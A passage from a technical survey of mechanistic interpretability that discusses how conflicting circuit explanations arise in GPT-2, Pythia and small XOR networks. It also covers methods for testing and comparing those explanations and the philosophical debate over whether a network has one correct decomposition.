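- Compare the direction with one derived from the components that are supposed to read it.

Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything passed between layers at a token position has to go through it.

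### Subspaces found without knowing the circuit

Distributed alignment search needs a researcher to propose a variable first. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, instead divide the whole residual stream into subspaces without using any task. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, learns a rotation $R$ and splits the rotated coordinates into blocks. It then minimises the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block:

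$$\min_R \frac{1}{N} \sum_s \sum_n \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big), \qquad \hat h_n = R h_n$$

Here $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in block $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour in that block. To see why this should help, suppose a layer stores two independent variables with ten possible values each. A block containing one variable has ten clusters, so every point has close neighbours. A block that mixes the variables can have up to 100 clusters, so with the same number of samples the nearest neighbour is usually farther away. The method starts with small blocks (32 dimensions each in GPT-2) and merges pairs that still share too much information.

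This objective gives some protection against the illusion. In the two-neuron example, the coordinate along $(0.71, 0.71)$ determines the one along $(0.71, -0.71)$, so the method should not separate those two directions. It should choose the original axes, where the second coordinate is constant and therefore shares no information with the first. The method also never uses the model's outputs, so it cannot select directions for their effect on the answer.

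Huang and Hahn trained the rotations on general text, then tested whether the blocks matched variables in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They swapped one block at a time between prompts that differ in a variable and measured the drop in logit difference. They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every block has the same effect and close to 1 if one block accounts for nearly all of the effect. They consider a value above 0.6 satisfactory.

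As a comparison, they grouped sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with similar directions and turned the groups into subspaces. The table gives the coefficient for the effects themselves and, after the slash, for the effects divided by the number of dimensions in each block:

| Variable | Learned blocks | SAE feature groups |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token, after layer 4 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.44 |
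| Position of the first "John", after layer 6 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.61 / 0.41 |
| Position of the first "John", after layer 8 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.39 |
| Repeated name, after layer 8 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.74 / 0.31 |

The second number matters because a very large block can have most of the effect by containing most of the layer's information. This probably explains the high first numbers for SAE feature groups after layer 8. The learned blocks scored 0.71 and the SAE groups 0.56 on an average that also included a test from another task and a third version of the score that adjusts for variance. No other comparison method scored above 0.38.

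The change of basis therefore preserves the previous token and the position well, while the repeated name seems to be spread over several blocks. Some caution is needed because Huang and Hahn used these same tests to choose the best of 24 training settings, whose average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. They also chose the best of several settings for the SAE groups. The scores also do not show whether position and name are in different blocks.

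The learned blocks and Makelov and colleagues' direction could describe the same position signal after layer 8. We could check this by measuring how much of the direction's length lies in the block with the largest effect on position. If most of it does, the direction refines the block. If the direction is spread over many blocks, either the blocks split the position signal or the direction includes something besides position.

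### Why removing and restoring information give different graphs

Two correct tests can select different edges for a circuit graph. The usual test runs the model on a normal prompt and removes information by replacing one component's activity with its activity on a corrupted prompt. The reverse test runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one component's normal activity. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* explains the differences by describing circuits as combinations of AND, OR and addition.

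Suppose two heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, each output 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later component combines them:

| Combination | Normal output | After removing $A_1$ | Corrupted output | After restoring $A_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing one of two heads reveals an AND relationship between them, because both are necessary, but misses an OR relationship, because the other head is enough. Restoring one head reveals OR but misses AND. Both tests reveal an additive relationship.

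Many search methods make permanent changes as they go, so the result can depend on the order in which they test components. Suppose $A_1$ and $A_2$ form an OR, where either one is enough. A greedy search that removes information and tests $A_1$ first will discard it, because $A_2$ is still there. $A_2$ is then essential, so the search keeps it. If the search tests $A_2$ first, it keeps $A_1$ instead. Two runs can therefore give different circuits that are both faithful but incomplete.

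Combining the two graphs can also mislead. Suppose the output is $(A_1 \wedge A_2) + (A_3 \vee A_4)$, which is 2 on the normal prompt. A greedy search that removes information might keep $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_4$, while one that restores information might keep $A_2$, $A_3$ and $A_4$. Their intersection, $A_2$ and $A_4$, gives only 1, because $A_2$ has no effect without $A_1$. Their union contains all four heads and gives 2, but it does not show that $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both necessary while $A_3$ and $A_4$ can replace each other.

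The paper proposes to recover this information by comparing the graphs. It assigns edges found only by removal to ANDs, edges found only by restoration to ORs, and edges found by both to additions. In the example, this rule labels $A_1$ and $A_3$ correctly but mislabels $A_2$ and $A_4$ as additive. Labels can also be wrong if one graph is much larger than the other, because additive edges may then appear only in the larger graph. The experiments therefore used graphs with equal numbers of edges.

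### Combining both tests on GPT-2 small

To find a single circuit, the paper adds the effects of removing and restoring each edge. It applies this to three search methods: a greedy search, a gradient estimate and learned masks that switch edges on or off. For the masks, it averages the results of two separate searches, because optimising both objectives together can make them interfere. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, including this one, the combined circuits were more complete than circuits of the same size found by removal alone, since removing them damaged the model more. With the greedy search and the masks, the combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by removal alone.

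The graphs add detail to the head-level account by showing how heads combine. AND gates mostly join heads from different groups. For example, an induction head needs input from both duplicate token and previous token heads. OR gates mostly join heads from the same group, such as several induction heads that send similar information to an S-inhibition head. The three name movers add their contributions to the output.

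Backup heads do not fit these categories neatly. Both branches of an ordinary OR are active on a normal prompt, but some backup heads copy the right name only after the name movers have been removed. Removing such a head from the intact model would change little, and restoring its normal activity on a corrupted prompt should not help much either, because it does not copy the name in normal runs. Wang and colleagues found these heads only because they removed all the name movers first. Testing a merged circuit therefore also requires removing several components together.

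Combining the tests makes circuits more stable across random seeds. Each search ran 30 times, and the paper compares the resulting circuits by counting the edges that differ between pairs. For circuits of 1,000 edges on this task, the combined test reduced the average difference by about 22 edges for the greedy search, 90 for the learned masks and 5 for the gradient estimate. These figures do not show how much the circuits still differed.

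Stability is also weak evidence that a circuit is complete. The gradient estimate varied least between seeds, but with removal alone it consistently misses both branches of an OR. Agreement between seeds doesn't imply agreement between methods either, as the small overlap between Li and Subramani's circuits showed.

Knowing which edges belong to ORs could also help to merge circuits for different tasks. Two circuits seem to conflict when one includes an edge that must be absent for the other task to work. If that edge is one branch of an OR in the first circuit, the other branch can replace it, and a single set of edges can serve both tasks. The paper leaves testing this idea to future work.

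## A small XOR network with tens of thousands of incompatible explanations

Different searches in GPT-2 small can return different circuits that all pass their tests, but the model is far too large for anyone to count them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. They found more than 45,000 explanations of this network that passed standard tests.

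Two explanations count as incompatible here if both answer the same question by the same method but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Explanations that are incompatible in this sense can both be correct, since two neurons could hold copies of the same value.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

One way to search is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues listed the possible subnetworks, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A cut-off turns each neuron's activation into 0 or 1, and the gate has to produce the same value from the values of the neurons that feed into it.

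The other way is to start with an algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both", and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), calculated for one variable at a time. An alignment passed only if every swap gave the predicted output.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each formula. The number of readings could have been higher, because the circuit-first search ignored those in which several neurons form one gate. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so these tests are easy to pass. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in parts that have no effect on those inputs.

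### Two readings that cannot be joined

Méloux and colleagues list individual explanations for another XOR network of the same size, which has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. One circuit uses four hidden neurons and has 24 readings. In two of them, the first layer computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). In the next layer, neuron $P$ computes "if NAND, then NOR" and neuron $Q$ computes "NAND or NOR".

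The two readings differ only in the output, which is "not $P$" in the one-neuron reading and "$Q$ and not $P$" in the two-neuron reading.

| Input | NAND | NOR | $P$ | $Q$ | Not $P$ | $Q$ and not $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No ordinary input | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both readings give XOR on every ordinary input. We can produce the combination in the last row by running the network on $(1, 0)$ and pasting in $Q$'s value from a run on $(1, 1)$. The one-neuron reading predicts that the output stays at 1, and the two-neuron reading predicts that it falls to 0, so at most one of them is right. A merged explanation can give the output neuron only one gate, so it can't contain both readings. The circuit-first test misses the conflict because it checks only combinations that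 ordinary inputs produce.

The cut-offs show that the 24 readings form six groups of four. The four readings in each group assign the same values to every neuron on every ordinary input. They differ only in what the gates would do with combinations that never occur, so swaps like the one above could rule out many of the readings.

The groups also differ in which of the two first-layer neurons computes NAND and which computes NOR, with each assignment appearing in half of the readings. Both assignments fit because each neuron's activation has three levels. It is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. A cut-off between the lower two levels gives NAND, and one between the upper two gives NOR. A variable with three values would include both readings, but the search allowed only two values. These readings can therefore be joined, unless they also include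 the claim that the distinction they leave out doesn't affect later neurons.

### Relabelling and apparent copies

In the algorithm-first search on the same network, four of 56 formulas had perfect alignments, 12 in total. Two of the formulas were

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big)$$

De Morgan's laws turn one into the other, and the alignments use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged, so the two differ only in labelling. The remaining two formulas are a similar pair. They compute XOR and then combine it with $A \vee B$, which doesn't change the result.

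Two explanations may place the value $A \vee B$ in different first-layer neurons. A joint test can show that it is wrong to combine these explanations by treating the neurons as spare copies. Suppose a network has three first-layer neurons. Neurons $u$ and $v$ are both 1 if at least one input is 1, and $w = A + B$. The output is 1 when $u + v - w$ is at least 1, which gives XOR.

We can try to explain this network with the formula $\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B)$, placing $\neg(A \wedge B)$ in $w$ (true if $w$ is below 2) and $A \vee B$ in $u$ alone. Every swap of a single variable then gives the predicted output. The same is true if we place $A \vee B$ in $v$ alone, so both alignments have perfect IIA.

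Suppose we run the network on $(0, 0)$ and paste in both variables from a run on $(1, 0)$. Both parts of the formula are true, so it predicts an output of 1. If the explanation places $A \vee B$ in $u$ alone, the network has $u = 1$, $v = 0$ and $w = 1$. The sum is 0, so the output is 0 and the explanation fails. Placing $A \vee B$ in $v$ alone fails in the same way. If we treat $u$ and $v$ as one unit and swap them together, the sum is 1 and the prediction is correct. This merged explanation passes every joint test, although neither of the originals does.

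The two alignments in the trained network must fail in the same way. The joint swap for one alignment puts the first layer in exactly the state that a single swap for the other alignment produces. That single swap passed its test by outputting 0, but the joint swap must output 1 to pass.

### Wider networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because that search considered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

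Training on more tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. When a network with three neurons per layer had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly with more gates. One likely reason is that a network with more to compute has fewer spare neurons.

This result suggests training networks on more tasks, but that does not help with a network that already exists. The result is also hard to extrapolate to language models, which learn many tasks but are far wider. Other changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit had more readings, so the total number of readings rose from about 107,000 to 285,000.

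The problem also occurs in image classification. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour of those layers. Combining any of these with the unchanged earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole classifier, so the classifier has at least 3,209 circuits as well.

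### Stricter tests and simpler explanations

Three of the same researchers later proposed a stricter test, the causal abstraction error, in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026). IIA compares only outputs, while this measure also compares intermediate variables and sets several of them at once. It also adds noise to the parts that an explanation leaves out, to check that they have no effect.

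They tested both measures on six explanations with deliberate, subtle faults. The new measure detected all six, and IIA detected two. The new measure should also reject both single-neuron alignments in the made-up network. For example, one alignment places $A \vee B$ in $u$ alone, so $v$ should not affect the output. But changing $v$ from 1 to 0 on the input $(1, 0)$ changes the output.

Rare mistakes take longer to find because the number of interventions needed is roughly proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the share of inputs on which the explanation is wrong. The measure also can't rule out alignments complex enough to fit almost any algorithm, like those of Sutter and colleagues, or give a reason to prefer one passing explanation over another.

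*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes methods for proving that a circuit stays faithful over continuous ranges of inputs and patched values, instead of testing it on samples. The methods can also guarantee that a circuit is minimal in one of several senses, but two different circuits can be equally small.

Preferring the simplest explanation has the same difficulty. In the XOR experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an explanation in favor of a completely different one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends comparing explanations by accuracy and simplicity, but leaves open how to measure simplicity. One obstacle, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), is that a short description of the parameters a network uses on some input is not necessarily a short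 description of its computation.

Choosing the simpler explanation can also mean choosing a false one. The one-neuron reading of XOR is simpler because it ignores $Q$, but it is wrong if changing $Q$ changes the output.

### Many circuits in language models

No one can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can compare the circuits that different searches find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model repeats a sequence of words it has already seen. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges, but edges found only for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

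The differences therefore looked like redundancy and noise in the search. To check that their method could detect real differences, the team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after a different cue. The method correctly found two mechanisms.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found less reassuring results on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of search and evaluation settings, all drawn from published work, and 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% of their edges or less. The circuits' agreement on which prompts they succeeded on was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). The most common conclusion was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers, and the next most common was that it is mainly in late layers.

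Mahale argues that these circuits can't all be versions of one mechanism. But about a third of them had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many were probably poor explanations rather than good ones that conflict.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternative explanations within small groups of neurons. One question leads from *The Lion King* through its main character, Simba, to the answer, Scar. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from a question about the main character made three small language models prefer "Simba" instead. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for this and similar questions.

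Two subsets with no neurons in common could often each change the answer. Among the questions where all 12 neurons together changed the answer, this happened in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Explanations that name different subsets are compatible if each claims only that its neurons are enough to change the answer. Yavuz also measured the larger subsets, whose joint effects were usually somewhat smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

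### Accepting several explanations

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also reports faithful, sparse circuits with little overlap for the same task, and recommends treating a behaviour as the product of many equivalent, competing mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may need just one explanation that works. Geiger and colleagues similarly find it hard to see what more one could demand of a causal explanation of a single, fixed behaviour.

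The position paper *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that a circuit includes every route to the answer. This would make it easier to see which explanations can coexist. But accepting several explanations does not make them compatible. For example, the two readings of XOR still predict different results when $Q$ changes.

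### Counting equivalent interpretations once

The equivalence test of Sun and Toneva could shorten the list of explanations, because it counts two interpretations as one if the same networks implement both. To compare two networks, it repeats these steps for $n$ rounds:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. The variants should still work in the same way.
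2. Measure the distance between networks by how badly a linear map converts the internal activations of one into those of the other.
3. For each network, check whether one of its variants is at least as close to another of its own variants as to a variant of the other network.

If $s$ is the number of times the answer in step 3 is yes, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Each round makes two comparisons. If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, about half the answers are yes, so $s$ is close to $n$ and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

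Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They built a transformer for each algorithm and trained 100 variants of it with different sizes and weights. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

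The indirect-object test used ten variants of each GPT-2 and Pythia model, made by changing attention heads outside the model's known circuit. The scores were high within each family and low between the two. This matches earlier work that found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models. But models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed.

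The procedure compares networks, so comparing a network with itself would give a score close to 1 whatever the explanations were. To compare two explanations of one network, we would have to make a separate set of variants for each explanation, changing only what it treats as irrelevant. The theory already allows this, because it defines the distance between two interpretations of one circuit as the largest distance from any implementation of either to the nearest implementation of the other.

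In the XOR examples, the one-neuron reading allows any change to $Q$, so a network with a scrambled $Q$ can implement it but not the two-neuron reading. The readings are therefore not equivalent. The two formulas related by De Morgan's laws have exactly the same implementations, so they count as one.

Researchers would have to fix the level of detail and the permitted alignments first. Sun and Toneva prove that without such limits, any two circuits that compute the same function count as equivalent, provided each has a component that doesn't affect its output. Even with suitable limits, equivalence only reduces the number of candidates. To find out which of the two XOR readings is false, someone still has to change $Q$ and look at the output.

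## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

If a network has one correct decomposition, at least one of two conflicting explanations is wrong, and researchers should keep looking. If it has several, they may be able to keep both explanations. They could also stop asking which decomposition is correct and choose the one that best suits their purpose. Philosophers have argued about similar choices for decades, mostly about minds and brains, and interpretability researchers have begun to use their arguments.

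### One function, many mechanisms

In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their brains are so different that pain is probably not the same physical state in all of them. The claim that different mechanisms can carry out the same function became known as multiple realizability.

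In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument to whole sciences. Reducing economics to physics would require laws that link each economic term to a physical one. But people can pay with shell beads, banknotes or cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. A physical description of every possible payment would be a long list joined by "or", and such a list would not appear in any law of physics. Economics can therefore have its own laws, even though every payment is a physical event.

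Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, objected that sciences classify things by what they can cause. If pain in humans and pain in octopuses have different physical causes and effects, they are different kinds of thing that share a name. Kim therefore accepted separate reductions for separate kinds of system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates this with temperature. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a vacuum has no molecules, so its temperature must be something else. Physicists still consider the reduction of temperature successful.

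Kim's local reductions link a mental state to a physical state only in systems with a certain structure. Similarly, the combined models that Pîslar and colleagues built for GPT-2 small link a variable to a subspace only on certain inputs. Two accounts that would conflict as general claims can therefore both be true when each is limited to its own systems or inputs.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro question how common multiple realization is. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, they write that it is supposed to rule out theories that identify mental states with brain states, so not every physical difference counts. Shapiro had argued earlier that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because they remove corks in the same way. If two devices work in very different ways, they may have so little in common that grouping them together explains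 almost nothing. In *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, Polger and Shapiro conclude that evidence for multiple realizability is harder to find than most philosophers have assumed.

By the same test, two circuits with different attention heads may be like the two corkscrews, if the heads do the same work in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues found something close to this in 75 circuits for one task, which shared most of what mattered. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that brains seem to realize one mental state in many ways partly because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. The level of detail can matter a lot for circuits too. In Li and Subramani's results, circuits looked far more consistent across prompts in heads and MLPs than in neurons.

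Multiple realizability is mainly about different systems. It explains why a correct account of addition in GPT-J may be wrong for Gemma, but it does not show that GPT-J itself has several correct decompositions. The idea can also apply within a single system. The philosopher Terence Horgan suggested that one person's brain might realize the same mental state in different ways at once. In a network, that would mean parallel mechanisms for one function, such as the three ways that language models find an answer in a list. A complete explanation of that network has to include all of these mechanisms.

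### One mechanism, many computations

The converse claim is that a single mechanism can carry out several computations, depending on how we label its states. This claim is more relevant to merging two explanations of one network.

Suppose a device has two inputs and one output, each at a high or low voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the device is an AND gate. If high means 0 and low means 1, it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate. The two descriptions describe the same behaviour with the labels exchanged, and anyone who knows both labellings can translate every prediction from one to the other.

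The philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a device for which this is less simple. It has three voltage ranges. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. We can count only high as 1, or count both medium and high as 1:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Only high is 1 | Medium and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
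| Low, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device is an AND gate under the first labelling and an OR gate under the second. Neither description implies the other, because each leaves out a difference that the other includes. Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf argue that this is normal, and that a system's physical behaviour usually does not determine which function it computes.

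The two descriptions can still be merged, because the first two columns of the table give a more detailed explanation from which we can derive both gates. The descriptions conflict only if someone also claims that the ignored difference has no effect on the rest of the system. To test that claim, we can change the output from medium to low and watch the components that receive it. On the AND reading, the output is 0 in both cases, so those components should not change. If a later component responds, the AND reading has left out something that the system uses.

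Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent determines which function the device computes. In a neural network, we can at least check which differences later layers respond to. If one component responds only to high outputs and another also responds to medium ones, the network uses the same device as both gates. Fresco and colleagues think that brain structures might have several functions in this way. Researchers can therefore keep two explanations that differ only in how they label or group a unit's values, but they still have to find out which groupings the network uses.

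### Parts whose boundaries do not coincide

Different decompositions can also be correct because they divide a system by different properties. In the 1970s, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt compared a piece of granite with a fruit fly. If we divide the granite by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity, we get much the same parts each time, because neighbouring grains differ in all these properties. If we divide the fly into organs, cell types or regions with similar chemical reactions, the boundaries of one division cross those of another. Each division is correct, but a biologist who uses only one will repeatedly find causes that it doesn't include.

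Networks seem to be more like the fly. Only some transcoder features match single neurons, so the two decompositions share some boundaries but not all. On Wimsatt's view, researchers should keep both the neurons and the transcoder features and work out how they overlap.

Organs and cell types are well-established ways of dividing the body, but anyone can produce a new decomposition of a layer by rotating its axes at random. Almost none of these decompositions will be worth keeping, even though nearly all will have boundaries that cross the neurons' boundaries. Boundaries that cross are therefore no evidence that a decomposition is correct, and each decomposition needs its own support from interventions.

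Carl Craver's account of neuroscience gives a stronger reason to combine explanations. In his view, fields such as psychology, anatomy and molecular biology explain memory together because each constrains the same mechanism. Psychologists find out what the mechanism has to do, anatomists find where its parts are, and molecular biologists find what those parts can do. Each finding rules out some possible mechanisms, and no field has to be reduced to another.

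The indirect-object work on GPT-2 small fits this description well, because the attention heads and the residual-stream direction each constrain the account of the position signal. If two constraints cannot both be satisfied, at least one is wrong or they concern different mechanisms, so on Craver's account researchers should keep looking.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against searching for one true decomposition. It criticises Sharkey and colleagues' description of the goal of decomposition as "carving neural networks at their joints", because the phrase suggests that a network has natural parts regardless of what anyone wants to explain. In biology, mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels,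 and neither level is more real than the other.

They therefore favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that do not reduce to one another. They want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They expect the best choice to depend on the aim, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. When two explanations differ, a pluralist will usually keep both.

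The biological example does not cover the hardest cases. An explanation in terms of ion channels adds detail to one in terms of firing neurons, so the two should never contradict each other about what the neuron does. Neurons and learned features, however, describe the same layer, and neither is a part of the other. Pluralism also can't make two contradictory predictions both true. The one-neuron and two-neuron readings of the XOR network lead to different predictions about what happens when someone changes the second neuron, so a pluralist whose aims include intervention still has to run that experiment.

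Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" sometimes means something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Following the philosophy of mind, they call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. This distinction can show where two explanations disagree. Both may agree that a model represents Texas, which is a claim about content, while one places the representation in a group of neurons and the other in a transcoder feature. They then disagree only about the vehicle, and even that disagreement may disappear if those neurons write in the feature's direction.

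### Testing the choice of units

Hu and colleagues draw on neuroscience to propose a test of which units are right for a given behaviour, which is to check the levels next to the one a researcher has chosen. For example, neuroscientists could still decode information about a task from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. An explanation based only on those neurons would have missed information spread across the whole population. Conversely, when researchers find a pattern across many units, Hu and colleagues recommend checking whether a few of those units are enough to explain the behaviour.

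Another of their examples shows how to decide between explanations that place the same function in different parts. When a mouse prepares a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain become active. Each half might maintain this activity alone, both might maintain copies of it, or each might depend on the other. Experimenters briefly silenced one half, and its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay that precedes the movement. The results suggest that either half can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other. Neither experiment alone would have been enough, for the same reason that researchers had to remove all the name movers in GPT-2 small to find their backups.

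Hu and colleagues also recommend checking what stays the same when the training run, task or model size changes. Individual features may vary between random seeds while the subspace they occupy stays the same, which suggests that the subspace is a better unit for that part of the network. The process can end with one preferred level or with several that each capture part of the mechanism. When explanations conflict, they advise continuing to look without assuming that only one will remain.

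Statisticians call a question unidentifiable if even unlimited data of the available kind would fit more than one answer. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that unidentifiable questions help explain why interpretability produces so many false discoveries. Their title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. Many interpretability methods similarly find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

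Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state the alternatives and report how uncertain they are. If two explanations fit all the data equally well, researchers should report both. With neural networks, unlike most brains, researchers can often get a different kind of data by intervening. Intervening on the second neuron lets them distinguish between the two XOR readings, which they could never do from input and output data alone.

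### Whether networks compute with a definite set of features

Many interpretability researchers have worked as if networks have natural parts. In the strongest version of this view, the strong feature hypothesis, a network stores every variable it computes with as a direction, and each direction has one meaning that people can understand. A long enough list of features, with the connections between them, would then describe the whole computation. If two dictionaries disagreed, that would mean only that at least one has not yet captured the true features. It is unclear how many researchers believe all of this, but a plan to list all of a model's features and check each one for safety depends on something close to it.

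There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that networks store many variables as directions. The strong version faces several objections:

- It is hard to say what counts as one meaning. "Dog" may be a simple concept or a combination of breeds, and nothing obvious determines which a network should store.
- Some variables may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step needs a counter, but the counter does not correspond to anything in the input or output.
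- A system can act on knowledge that it does not store anywhere. A chess program may prefer a move because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, and no single internal state need contain the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such knowledge tacit.
- A feature may show that a network recognises Arabic without explaining how. It could respond to the alphabet or to grammar, and these would be very different mechanisms.

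These objections suggest that a list of features would leave gaps even if every feature on it were real, though they do not show that feature explanations are wrong. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe another gap in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They also want to read a network like a computer program, but even perfect features would have to interact through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are features. Suppose three features share a plane, with directions 120° apart. Writing 1 along the first direction sends −0.5 to anything that reads either of the others, because $\cos 120° = -0.5$. The weights therefore appear to connect all three features, even if the network never uses them together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

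A network may have no single right list of features. For example, a network might sort pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One of its layers has a coordinate for colour (1 for blue, −1 for red) and another for shape (1 for egg, −1 for cube), so a blue egg is $(1, 1)$ and a red cube is $(-1, -1)$. We can describe this layer with two features, colour and shape, or with four, one for each kind of object. If we have only twenty pictures, we could also use twenty features, one for each picture. All three descriptions fit, though the one with two features seems the most natural.

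Suppose the layer belongs to a larger network that also records fur and translucency, and that only the blue eggs are furry and only the blue cubes are translucent. A blue egg becomes $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ and a blue cube becomes $(1, -1, 0, 1)$. The colour and shape features now miss a third of a blue egg's squared length. Four object features rebuild every picture perfectly, with only one active at a time, so a sparse autoencoder would probably learn those instead. The better description has changed, although the network stores colour and shape exactly as before.

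If later layers read colour and shape separately, the two original features still have an advantage. Changing only the colour of a blue egg gives $(-1, 1, 1, 0)$, a furry red egg, which none of the four object features describes. But the object features would be useful for checking the network's behaviour one kind of object at a time, as programmers do when they divide inputs into cases. Researchers can keep both lists for different purposes, as long as they do not treat the object features as the variables that the later layers read.

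### The case for neurons as the natural units

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* defends a different version of the view that networks have natural parts. It argues that these parts are the neurons and that researchers were wrong to give up on them. In a famous early example of superposition, an image network seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

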